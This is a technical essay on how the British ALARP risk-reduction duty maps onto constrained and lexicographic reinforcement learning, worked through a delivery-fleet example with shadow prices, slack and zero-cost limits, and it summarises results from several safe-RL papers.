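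A capability threshold leaves the same gap as a risk limit, because once a company has the safeguards the threshold requires, it doesn't have to consider whether another cheap one would reduce risk further. Standard descriptions of risk management can also leave this question out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes mitigation as reducing risk until it is acceptable. It also warns that new safety practices in frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

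Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, come closer to the reasoning behind ALARP. They object that AI developers tend to call a finished model safe because tests have not found a problem with it. Aerospace engineers instead rely on decisions that reduced risk throughout the design, and treat tests as only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because the method comes from regulation that sets goals and lets operators argue how they have met them.

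Companies can also loosen thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's lower standards would be a weak excuse under ALARP, since they do not make a precaution less effective.

### Harm without an upper bound

Some AI researchers worry about accidents that could kill everyone. The disproportion test can give an answer for such accidents as long as the harm is finite. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of killing all eight billion people by one in a billion. It avoids 8 expected deaths, so at an ALARP price of £6m per death avoided, the developer may have to spend up to £48m on it.

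The sum seems less strange when divided among the people protected. If they value their safety at £2m per statistical death, each would pay a fifth of a penny for this reduction, or £16m in total, and the disproportion factor triples that. But V measures what people would pay for small changes in risk. If a safeguard lowered the chance by ten percentage points, each person's share by the same calculation would be £200,000, which most people do not have.

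Uncertainty about the probability is a more serious difficulty. The developer may have to sacrifice £48bn if the safeguard lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, but only £48,000 if it lowers it by one in a trillion. Nobody has records of similar accidents from which to estimate that chance, so the error could be far larger than the factor of three that HSE worries about.

The test fails if the harm is infinite, for example because an analyst counts an endless series of future generations. The expected harm is then infinite both before and after any safeguard that leaves some chance of extinction, so the difference is undefined. If the analyst instead treats any fall in the probability of extinction as worth an unlimited amount, no finite sacrifice is disproportionate, and the developer must take every precaution that helps at all, including stopping work if that is safest.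 If stopping also carries some risk of extinction, perhaps because the technology could have prevented another disaster, the developer must choose whichever option has the lower total probability of extinction, whatever the expense.

A regulator that wants to allow such work while some avoidable risk remains must either put a finite value on the harm or limit its probability. A probability limit might have to be very strict. HSE's guideline for major industrial accidents limits the chance of an accident that kills 50 people to 1 in 5,000 a year, which amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and no developer could show that an AI system meets that limit.

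## When a policy at the limit still meets the duty

An operator that uses its whole risk budget can still satisfy the ALARP duty if any further reduction in risk would require a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. In a CMDP, one can check this by comparing the shadow price of the limit, λ*, with the ALARP price, κV. This test is derived from the boundary theorem and official guidance and is not settled law.

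### A price on every expected death

Under British safety policy, an operator must keep its risk below the tolerability limit and also make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Ministry of Defence (2019) requires someone to formally assess the safety risks of its own equipment and declare them both tolerable and ALARP. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, explains that meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. A risk can still be unacceptably high after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it, and it can be very low before the operator has done so.

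An objective with both requirements is:

maximise J_r(π) − κV · J_c(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The agent now maximises J_r − κV·J_c subject to J_c ≤ d, where J_r is the yearly benefit in money, J_c is the expected number of deaths per year and d is the tolerability limit. This deducts κV for every expected death, including those below the limit. At the fleet's ALARP price of κV = £6m, the best mix under the limit of 0.07 scores £964k − 0.07 × £6m = £544k. Mode C scores £860k − 0.03 × £6m = £680k, so the agent chooses C.

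Moving to a safer policy raises this score whenever the benefit given up per expected death avoided is less than κV. Once the agent has found the highest-scoring policy, no safer policy with a lower score would pass the disproportion test. If two policies tie for the highest score, the operator should take the safer one, because a duty-holder may not refuse a measure at exactly the ALARP price.

A Lagrangian training program needs one change to pursue this objective:

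new λ = max(κV, λ + k × (estimated cost − d))

This change keeps the charge from ever falling below κV, whereas in the ordinary version it can fall to zero while the agent is below its limit. The fleet's charge would settle at £6m per expected death, and the company would run C.

In British law, the duty to reduce risk below the limit is generally more binding than the limit itself, though an engineer might assume the reverse. Fingleton points out that ALARP is a legal duty, whereas the tolerability framework is regulators' policy. Some limits are law, such as the yearly radiation dose limits for workers and the public.

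### The shadow-price test

Suppose the best constrained policy is exactly on the limit. If the operator tightens the limit by a small amount ε, it loses about λ*ε of benefit and avoids ε expected deaths. The shadow price is therefore the sacrifice per expected death avoided for the cheapest small reduction in risk. If λ* is below κV, that reduction is reasonably practicable and the operator has failed to make it. A policy that saturates the limit can meet the duty only if

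λ* ≥ κV

Larger reductions in risk need no separate check, because the cost per expected death avoided never falls as the operator moves down the trade-off curve. If the first small reduction costs at least κV per expected death avoided, any larger reduction also costs at least that much on average.

The Lagrangian gives the same result. The priced objective already subtracts κV per expected death, and the limit can add a further penalty μ. At a best policy on the limit, the two penalties must add up to the shadow price, so μ = λ* − κV. For the fleet's limit of 0.07, μ would have to be £1.2m − £6m = −£4.8m. But μ cannot be negative, so an agent with the priced objective stays below the limit.

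A corner of the trade-off curve, such as mode B at a limit of exactly 0.05, has two shadow prices, £1.2m for loosening the limit and £4m for tightening it. The duty concerns reductions in risk, so the test must use £4m. With a disproportion factor of 1, the ALARP price is £2m, so B passes because £4m is higher. An engineer who used £1.2m would wrongly conclude that the company has to reduce risk further.

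The test also assumes that the policy is the best one within the limit. An even mix of A and C lies below the trade-off curve. It fails the duty at any shadow price, because switching to B would gain the company £10k a year and avoid 0.015 deaths.

Trained neural networks often fall short of the trade-off curve in this way, but there is a partial test for them. The update used by Fan and colleagues contains the ratio g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖², where g_r and g_c are the reward and cost gradients. They use it to calculate how much reward an agent gains by using a little more of its risk budget. For small changes, the same ratio gives the reward lost when the agent reduces its risk instead. If the ratio is less than κV, the agent could reduce its risk without losing too much reward, so the policy fails the duty. A higher ratio does not prove that the policy passes, because some other change to the network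 might avoid the same harm with a smaller loss of reward.

### Limits of 0.07 and 0.02

At a limit of 0.07, the fleet's shadow price is £1.2m, a fifth of the £6m ALARP price, so the best constrained policy fails to meet the duty. It would fail even with a disproportion factor of 1, because £1.2m is less than the £2m value of preventing a fatality.

At a limit of 0.02, C is no longer allowed. The best policy is an even mix of C and D, which brings in £760k a year, and the limit's shadow price is £10m. This policy uses its whole risk budget and still meets the duty, because moving to D would give up £100k to avoid 0.01 deaths, or £10m per death avoided, and stopping altogether would cost £38m per death avoided.

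The limit of 0.02 is stricter than the duty. Under the duty alone, the company could stop at C's 0.03, but the limit makes it pay £10m per expected death prevented to go from there to 0.02. A saturating policy meets the ALARP duty only when the limit is at least as strict as the duty. This is probably unusual in Britain, where most industries are already far below the upper limits on individual risk.

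The disproportion factor determines which mode the company should run. The table gives each policy's score, which is its yearly benefit minus κV for each expected death.

| Policy | κ = 1 (£2m) | κ = 3 (£6m) | κ = 10 (£20m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best mix at 0.07 | £824k | £544k | −£436k |
| B | £840k | £640k | −£60k |
| C | £800k | £680k | £260k |
| D | £640k | £600k | £460k |
| E (stopped) | £0 | £0 | £0 |

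B is best at a factor of 1, C at 3 and D at 10. C stays best for any factor between 2 and 5. The company would have to stop only if the factor were above 33. The mix at 0.07 is not the best policy in any column.

### Whether the company must go to C or to D

Both the priced objective and a separate test of each further step lead to C. But HSE tells its staff to compare each option with the present situation, and its major-hazards division wants inspectors to judge every option, or combination of options, against the same baseline case. On this reading, a company on the mix at 0.07 must go to D, because the average sacrifice of about £5.1m per death avoided is below £6m.

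Both readings give the same answer on whether a policy at the limit meets the duty. If λ* is below κV, the policy fails under both, because the operator could reasonably make a small further reduction in risk. If λ* is κV or more, the policy meets the duty, because every safer policy costs at least κV per death avoided, whether the operator counts from the present situation or from the previous step. The readings differ only in how far an operator that fails the test must reduce risk.

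The baseline reading becomes hard to defend once the company can mix modes. Suppose it runs D for 91% of the year and stops for the other 9%, about 33 days. Compared with the mix at 0.07, this schedule gives up £363k and avoids 0.061 expected deaths, or just under £6m per expected death avoided. It passes and is safer than D, so the baseline reading requires it. But the 33 idle days cost £66m per expected death avoided. At £6m per expected death, the schedule scores £546k, barely more than the £544k of the mix it replaces.

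The same problem arises with separate devices. Suppose cameras would avoid 0.02 deaths a year for £10k, and better brakes would avoid another 0.02 for £200k. The brakes alone cost £10m per death avoided, so they fail the test. The two together cost £5.25m per death avoided, so a company that considers them together must buy both, but a company that fitted the cameras last year need not buy the brakes.

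A company could also avoid a cheap measure by combining it with an expensive one. If the brakes cost £290k, the package costs £7.5m per death avoided, and the company could refuse the cameras along with the brakes. The guidance does not allow this. HSE wants the sacrifice claimed for a measure to relate to that measure only, and ONR expects operators to consider partial options as well as combinations.

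Other passages also support the step-by-step reading. ONR describes the test as weighing the sacrifice that "a further safety measure" would require against the risk reduction it would achieve. ONR reduces the matter to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't the operator do it? For a company that has reached C, the answers concern only the step to D.

HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which covers design, suggests starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest whenever the operator can show that an option is not reasonably practicable. If the company compared each fleet mode with its neighbour, it would reject E at £66m per death avoided, reject D at £10m and accept C at £4m. If it compared every mode with the mix at 0.07, it would accept D. The design guidance doesn't specify which comparison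 to make, but it recommends the procedure partly because doing so reveals "step changes in risk or sacrifice" between options, which are clearest when neighbours are compared.

The step-by-step reading is better supported overall. HSE was probably thinking of separate precautions added to an existing site. If the operator judges each of those precautions alone, comparing it with the present situation gives the same answer as comparing steps. The literal wording still allows an inspector to ask for D, so a company that stops at C should be ready to explain why the £5.1m average is misleading.

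### Rewards and harms in money

The test compares two sums of money, but many learning problems do not measure reward in money. In the robot task used by Fan and colleagues, the agent earns points for reaching goals, so its shadow price is in points per unit of cost. Some rewards are easy to convert. If the fleet's reward counted parcels, each worth £4 after expenses, a shadow price of 300,000 parcels per expected death would equal £1.2m. The conversion fails if the designers have added points to help the agent learn, such as a bonus for smooth driving, because the shadow price then includes rewards that nobody would pay for. If the agent's cost is a count of near misses, the operator must also estimate how many near misses there are for each death.

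A count of deaths also leaves out injuries. At 2003 prices, HSE values avoiding a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200 and a serious one at £20,500. In its example of an explosion at a chemical plant, the injuries avoided add 39% to the value of the deaths avoided. If the same proportion applied to the fleet, the ALARP price would rise from £6m to about £8.3m per expected death. C would still be the right choice, but D would be closer to becoming compulsory.

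Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure for large accidents. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, whereas J_c counts them equally. In its guidance for major-accident sites, since withdrawn, HSE nevertheless preferred to use expected deaths, because research at the time had questioned explicit weightings for large accidents. Vans rarely kill many people at once, so the choice of measure hardly affects the fleet's result.

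### Lost profit as a sacrifice

The priced objective counts all the benefit an operator gives up as sacrifice. The guidance largely supports this, since ONR allows an operator to count lost profit, for instance from a power station outage.

Awkwardly, this means that a company that earns more per delivery may be allowed to take more risk. Suppose a rival runs identical vans on identical roads but earns enough from each delivery that each safety step costs it twice as much. Its step from B to C then costs £8m per death avoided, so it may stop at B, while the less profitable company must go to C. HSE's refusal to consider what a company can afford does not remove this difference, which comes from the earnings lost in the safer mode and not from the company's wealth.

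The fleet example also assumes that changing modes is free. If C needed new equipment costing £200k, the company could spread that cost over the equipment's life. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, this would add £20k a year. Moving from B to C would then cost £5m per death avoided instead of £4m, which still passes. If the company planned to close in two years, the move would cost £9m per death avoided, and the company could refuse to make it. For nuclear sites, ONR may accept this kind of argument only if the closing date cannot change, and typically only if it is no more than ten years away.

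Some safer policies may not count as options. HSE says it could not reject a design if doing so would prevent the undertaking from going ahead and the business had no other way to achieve its essential purpose. It would instead ask how to reduce the design's risks. If the fleet existed to carry blood to hospitals overnight, and only A and B included night deliveries, the company could argue that C would defeat its purpose. HSE expects such cases to be rare. A designer would have to remove the excluded modes from the learning problem, because the priced objective counts the end of the business as another financial loss.

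### An uncertain and changing price

A single disproportion factor may not suit every level of risk. HSE's major-hazards division uses a factor of at least 10 at the tolerability limit, where a saturating policy operates. If 0.02 were the fleet's tolerability limit, the ALARP price there would be at least £20m. The shadow price is £10m, so the policy that passed with a factor of 3 would fail. If the factor changes with risk, the objective's charge for risk must change too.

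The factor could change if the government adopts the proportionality test that Fingleton's taskforce recommended. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the proposal to matter well beyond the nuclear industry, so it could affect a delivery company. Even with a factor of 1, the company could not stay on the mix at 0.07.

The value of preventing a fatality also changes over time. If it rose by 2% a year, as HSE assumes, and the fleet's benefits and risks stayed the same, the ALARP price would pass £10m after 26 years and D would become compulsory, but an agent trained once with a fixed price would still be running C.

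Errors in the risk estimates can be larger than any of these changes. HSE's major-hazards division warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the fleet causes more deaths than the company thinks, in the same proportion in every mode, each death avoided costs less than the calculation shows. The mix at 0.07 would pass only if the true number of deaths were a fifth of the estimate or less. The policy at 0.02 is less secure, and would fail if the true number were more than about 1.7 times the estimate.

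### Lowering the limit

A designer who wants to keep the ordinary CMDP could lower d until the shadow price equals the ALARP price. For the fleet, that limit is 0.03, the corner of the trade-off curve where the shadow price jumps from £4m to £10m. An agent that uses the whole budget will then run C, which is also the optimal policy under the priced objective.

When operators plan work involving radiation, they already set "dose constraints" below the legal dose limits, as Fingleton describes. For workers, the legal limit is 20 mSv a year, and constraints typically range from a few mSv to 15 mSv. For members of the public, the limit is 1 mSv, and the recommended constraint for a single source is at most 0.3 mSv.

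The designer has to know the trade-off curve to find the right limit. One could search for that limit by training an agent, lowering the limit if the final charge is below κV, and training again. But the final charge can be a poor estimate of the shadow price, as it was for the inspection spacecraft whose penalty stayed positive while part of its budget went unused. With the priced objective, the agent finds the right level of risk for a given κV, so the designer doesn't need to search for a limit.

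A limit set this way also goes out of date when the curve changes. Suppose new brakes halve the deaths in every mode at no cost. The step from A to B now costs £2.4m per death avoided and the step from B to C costs £8m, so the company should run B, with 0.025 expected deaths. But under the old limit of 0.03, the agent runs A on one day in five. It gives up part of the safety gained from the brakes to earn another £12k a year, and its shadow price of £2.4m is too low to meet the duty.

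Growth causes the opposite error. If the company doubles in size, and every mode has twice the benefit and twice the deaths, each step to a safer mode still costs the same per death avoided. C is therefore still the right mode, although it now has 0.06 expected deaths. To meet the old limit of 0.03, the company has to run D three quarters of the time. This costs it £300k a year compared with C, or £10m for each death avoided, which is more than the duty requires. HSE expects duty-holders to keep risks and precautions under review as circumstances and technology change, and an operator that relies on a lowered limit would have to recalculate it each time.

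A lowered limit can also do worse than a price when the company underestimates risk. Suppose the company's model predicts only a third of the true deaths in each mode. With the priced objective, the agent chooses B, which really causes 0.05 deaths a year. With a limit of 0.03, it runs A 80% of the time and B 20%. The model predicts 0.03 deaths a year for that mix, but the true figure is 0.09, above even the original tolerability limit of 0.07.

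## Putting safety first: lexicographic objectives and zero limits

The priced objective needs a disproportion factor, a value for each death avoided and a reward measured in money. A designer who doesn't want to choose these numbers can rank safety above reward outright. A lexicographic objective is an ordered list of goals in which a lower goal counts only among options that are equally good on every higher one. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. With safety first, a policy π₁ is better than π₂ if

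J_c(π₁) < J_c(π₂), or J_c(π₁) = J_c(π₂) and J_r(π₁) > J_r(π₂)

The best policy therefore has the lowest possible expected cost, and the highest reward among the policies that achieve it. In the fleet example, only E has no expected deaths, so the company stops running the fleet. Reward still decides between policies with the same expected cost. If the company could rent out its idle yard for £50k a year without risk to anyone, the agent would choose to do so.

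### Absolute priority and the ALARP duty

A lexicographic agent makes every possible reduction in risk, so it has no risk budget to use up. In ALARP terms, its disproportion factor κ is infinite. The law requires less. In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". When the fleet moves from D to E, the company gives up £66m per expected death avoided, 11 times the ALARP price of £6m.

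Any finite factor above 33 would also stop this fleet, but an infinite factor can give a different result as D becomes safer. Suppose engineers reduce D's risk to one expected death in a million years. Stopping would then cost £660bn per death avoided, so the duty would let D run at any factor below 330,000, while the lexicographic agent would still stop.

A company that follows such an agent meets the duty, because it cannot reduce the risk any further and the law allows it to do more than necessary. But, like a rule against any risk of death, this objective would shut down most useful activities.

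### Algorithms for ordered goals

In *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) brought ordered goals into reinforcement learning from earlier work on planning. Their example is a hungry ass halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other. An ass that refuses to lose either plate stays in the middle and starves. They suggest that it first make sure it eats enough to survive, and then lose as few plates as possible.

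Their algorithm learns a separate Q-value for each goal. A Q-value estimates the total reward or cost that will follow if the agent takes a given action now and then follows its policy. In each situation, the algorithm keeps only the actions with the best Q-value for the first goal, then the best of those for the second, and so on. Gábor and colleagues point out that the lower goals are useful only if the first goal has several equally good solutions.

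Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so a strict filter would usually leave one action and ignore reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding a small tolerance τ. For an agent that puts safety first, their value-based method keeps an action a in situation s if

Q_c(s, a) ≤ (lowest Q_c of any action in s) + τ

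It then picks the action with the highest reward estimate among those it has kept, again within τ. The method provably finds a lexicographically optimal policy in problems with finitely many situations and actions, provided τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. In the fleet, the smallest gap in expected deaths is the 0.01 between D and E. Any tolerance below 0.01 leaves only E, while a tolerance of 0.01 also admits D, which the agent then picks for its £660k.

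A designer usually cannot know the smallest gap beforehand. Skalse and colleagues therefore also prove that, for any tolerance τ, the agent's total discounted cost in the long run exceeds the lowest possible by at most τ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, a tolerance of 0.001 at each step allows an excess of up to 0.02.

Their policy-based method adjusts the policy directly and resembles the Lagrangian programs used for CMDPs. It holds the cost close to the lowest value found so far, c_best, while it raises the reward:

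new λ = max(0, λ + k × (estimated cost − c_best − τ))

The program optimizes both goals at once but adjusts more slowly for the lower-priority one, so the higher-priority one settles first. τ shrinks towards zero during training, but it has to start above zero because the Lagrangian argument requires some policy to be strictly within the limit (Slater's condition).

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that a multiplier of this kind still trades one goal against the other while the agent learns. Their method forbids every action outside the tolerance by giving it a value of minus infinity, which no amount of reward can outweigh. The method also handles continuous actions, such as the force in a robot's joint, which a program cannot list and filter one by one.

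Researchers still use the strict ordering. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises its expected number of norm violations, then tries to avoid escaping norms by making them no longer apply, and maximises reward last.

### Tests in three simulated environments

Skalse and colleagues compared one value-based agent, LDQN, and two policy-based agents, LA2C and LPPO, with three constrained methods. RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within bounds, and VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a set amount. They ran every method ten times in each environment.

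In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. All the methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour. LDQN earned the most reward of the safer agents, roughly as much as ordinary algorithms that ignored the cost. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost more but earned less reward.

GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent one time in ten. LDQN was the safest agent there but earned no reward. If the random pushes make every route to the goal slightly dangerous, an agent that puts safety first should stay away from the goal, just as the fleet should stop. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward of any method. They were less safe than LDQN and about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.

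In Intersection, a car must cross a junction in dense traffic. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. No method did noticeably better on collisions than a car that acted at random, but the agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the lexicographic agents pursued the second goal when the first proved too hard. A safety regulator would instead see a car that learned to drive through the junction without learning to avoid collisions, even though its objective ranked any reduction in collisions above any number of completed trips.

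The comparison shows that the lexicographic methods could compete with constrained ones in 2022. It does not rank them on a common task, because each constrained method had to meet a limit, while the lexicographic agents had to reduce cost as far as they could.

### Giving up continuity

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out which preferences a lexicographic objective represents. It starts from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built on four axioms about preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each.

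- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: if the agent prefers p to q, it still prefers p after both have been mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mix of p and r is exactly as good as q.

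An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single number. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies all but continuity acts as if it were maximising a list of numbers in order of priority.

Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Suppose the safe outcomes are winning £1m and winning £1, and the unsafe outcome is a fatal accident. Continuity requires some gamble between £1m and the accident to be as good as getting £1 for certain. Under Safety First no such gamble exists, because any gamble with a chance of an accident is worse than £1, and the only one without that chance is a certain £1m, which is better.

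Ordinary behaviour does not fit this axiom. Someone who drives across town to save £5 accepts a small chance of a fatal crash. The ALARP calculation doesn't fit it either, because the value of preventing a fatality, V, comes from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If people always put safety first, they would pay everything they had for even the smallest reduction, and V would not be finite.

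The CMDP departs further from the axioms, because it violates independence as well as continuity. Under the fleet's limit of 0.07 expected deaths, it prefers B to A because A breaks the limit. Now suppose that the company stops (E) on half of all days. Running A on the other days brings in £500k with 0.05 expected deaths, and running B brings in £470k with 0.025. Both plans meet the limit, so the CMDP now prefers the one with A, while a lexicographic agent prefers B in both cases.

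Keeping independence allows simpler policies. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, a lexicographic problem always has a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. In a CMDP, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

The simplest version of their theory has only one level of unsafe outcome, so an accident that kills ten people counts as no worse than one that kills one person. The agent minimises the probability of an accident, not the expected number of deaths. A designer who wants the number of deaths to matter would need a longer list of goals or a different first goal.

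A very large penalty can sometimes have the same result as giving safety absolute priority. With a charge of £70m per expected death, the best policy is to stop the fleet, as it is under a lexicographic objective. But *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, outside special cases, no single reward function ranks all policies as a lexicographic objective does. Suppose one plan runs A on a tenth of days and stops the fleet on the rest, earning £100k with 0.01 expected deaths. Another runs D on 99% of days and C on 1%, earning £662k with 0.0102 expected deaths. The lexicographic objective ranks the first plan higher, while the £70m charge ranks the second higher. The order of policies below the best matters because training often stops at one of them.

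Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that nobody is willing to trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon. ALARP requires weighing safety against sacrifice, so a strict ordering cannot express its reasoning.

### Slack brings the limit back

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, found strict orderings "too rigid" because they rule out accepting even a minimal risk in return for a large saving. They therefore introduced slack, the amount by which the designer will let a higher-priority goal fall short of its best value, and they want it to be large enough to allow such trades. The tolerance τ in the methods of Skalse and colleagues is also a slack, but *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that τ must be very small,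 which keeps their ordering strict in effect.

With slack, the problem turns back into a CMDP. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, solve it in stages. For two goals, their program first finds the lowest attainable cost, c_min, and then solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ c_min + τ

For the fleet, c_min is zero because the company can stop operating. A slack of 0.02 is therefore equivalent to a limit of 0.02, and the best policy is the even mix of C and D, which brings in £760k a year. This policy uses all the slack, as the boundary theorem predicts, so the agent again reaches its limit, although this limit is measured from the best attainable safety.

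Miura and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two paths to a goal. The upper path has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3 on the first objective, the best policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3, which uses all the slack and reduces the expected second cost to 0.7. A deterministic policy must take the upper path every time.

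Some methods apply slack to each action separately, which can leave part of it unused. If the fleet's agent may choose only modes within 0.02 deaths of the safest, it can choose D or E. It picks D, which earns £660k and uses half the slack. Miura and colleagues warn that policies found this way can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The rest of the slack goes unused because the method of choosing is cruder, and the agent would use it if the method allowed.

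The mix of C and D meets the ALARP duty, but a slack of 0.05 would select B, which does not meet it. To select C, the designer would need a slack of 0.03, and finding that number takes the same knowledge of the trade-off curve as finding the right limit.

Slack also allows a fixed amount of risk, regardless of how much the agent gains by taking it. Suppose another company has only two modes. One earns £500,000 a year with no deaths, and the other earns £500,001 with 0.02 expected deaths. With a slack of 0.02, the agent would choose the second mode for an extra pound a year. Wray and colleagues wanted to permit a large saving for a minimal risk, but slack limits the risk without requiring the saving to be large.

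### What slack gains over a fixed limit

The main advantage of lexicographic methods is that the designer need not know in advance how safe the system can be, which Skalse and colleagues give as a reason to prefer them. Miura and colleagues add that a limit may be too tight for any policy to meet, whereas slack always leaves at least one policy to choose from.

Suppose accidents at the depot cause 0.04 expected deaths a year in every mode, even when the vans are idle. Then no policy can meet a limit of 0.03. A slack of 0.03 permits a total of 0.07, so the company runs C as before. If better lighting later halves the depot deaths, the permitted total falls to 0.05 and the company still runs C. Under a fixed limit of 0.07, the company would switch from C to B, which would cancel the whole improvement.

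Slack does not protect every improvement in this way. If new brakes halve the deaths from driving, the lowest attainable risk stays the same, so the agent uses the improvement to earn more.

Slack measured from the best attainable safety can also permit too much risk. If the depot caused 0.08 deaths a year, the agent would accept a total of 0.11, above the tolerability limit of 0.07. Solving a CMDP would show that no policy meets the limit, which the company needs to know. A designer who uses slack should therefore check the result against the tolerability limit separately.

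Skalse and colleagues also suggest setting the tolerance as a share of the best attainable value. This helps when the designer does not know the scale of the cost. But the best attainable value for the original fleet is zero, so the tolerance would also be zero and the fleet would stop again.

Methods described as lexicographic may also contain an ordinary limit. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents from recorded data, first to minimise cost and then to maximise reward. In the second stage, the agent only has to keep its cost within a budget set by the designer while staying close to the recorded behaviour, so it may lose some of the safety it gained in the first stage. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better performance than constrained baselines, but their second stage does not reward the agent for staying below the budget.

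### A cost limit of zero

Another way to remove the risk budget is to set it to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit suits quantities such as battery use or wear, but not collisions between robots and people. Where any nonzero amount is catastrophic, they see no meaningful "acceptable" level. They also object that researchers tune positive limits for each task like any other training setting, although the limit is supposed to define what the agent must achieve.

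A zero limit is hard to train with. No agent can go below a limit of zero, so the penalty in a Lagrangian program can only rise. If the penalty starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it grows too high, the agent stays permanently overcautious.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older method, has a different problem. When it finds no policy near the current one that meets the limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible. Wagner and colleagues describe an agent that must pass through a second state to earn its reward. In that state, one action is safe and another is risky. The agent could learn to take the safe action, but CPO also reduces cost by making it visit the state less often. CPO never restores those visits, so the agent permanently loses reward.

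SB-TRPO requires only part of the possible reduction at each step. The program looks at policies close to the current policy π_k and finds the lowest cost among them, c*_k. It then chooses the nearby policy with the highest reward that satisfies

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β ( J_c(π_k) − c*_k )

The safety bias β is a number between 0 and 1, and Wagner and colleagues use 0.75. If the current cost is 8 and the lowest nearby cost is 4, the next policy must have a cost of at most 5. Within that limit, the program can raise reward.

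For large networks, the program approximates this by mixing two steps, one that raises reward fastest and one that lowers cost fastest. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. A safety bias of 0.75 requires a reduction of 3, so the program gives the cost step a weight of 5/6 and the reward step a weight of 1/6.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest attainable value. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest value among policies with that cost, so the method converges to the lexicographic optimum. This optimum exists even when zero cost is impossible, whereas a CMDP with a limit of zero then has no solution.

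They tested it on seven simulated robot tasks against ten earlier methods, all with a limit of zero, and trained each method five times. The table compares it with CPO. An episode is safe if it has no violations. The safe reward counts every unsafe episode as zero.

| Task | Safe episodes, SB-TRPO | Safe episodes, CPO | Safe reward, SB-TRPO | Safe reward, CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Circle | 99% | 99% | 7.5 | 0.96 |
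| Point Push | 79% | 77% | 0.33 | −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71% | 93% | 0.38 | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 86% | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 82% | 1.4 | −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 100% | 860 | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 99% | 48 | −3.8 |

SB-TRPO combined safety and reward better than CPO on most tasks. But a strict safety-first ranking would place CPO higher on Car Push, Point Goal and Car Goal, however little it achieved there. On Car Goal, about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes included a violation. The convergence proof covers an idealized version of the method, and Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when using the trained agent.

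They also gave the earlier methods a limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the agents used the allowance and became much less safe, but earned little more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly fell. If the violations were real injuries, an ALARP assessor would ask what justified accepting them for such small gains in reward.

A zero limit makes sense for a robot that can do its job without touching anything dangerous, but like a strict ordering, it stops the fleet from operating.

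### Performance before safety

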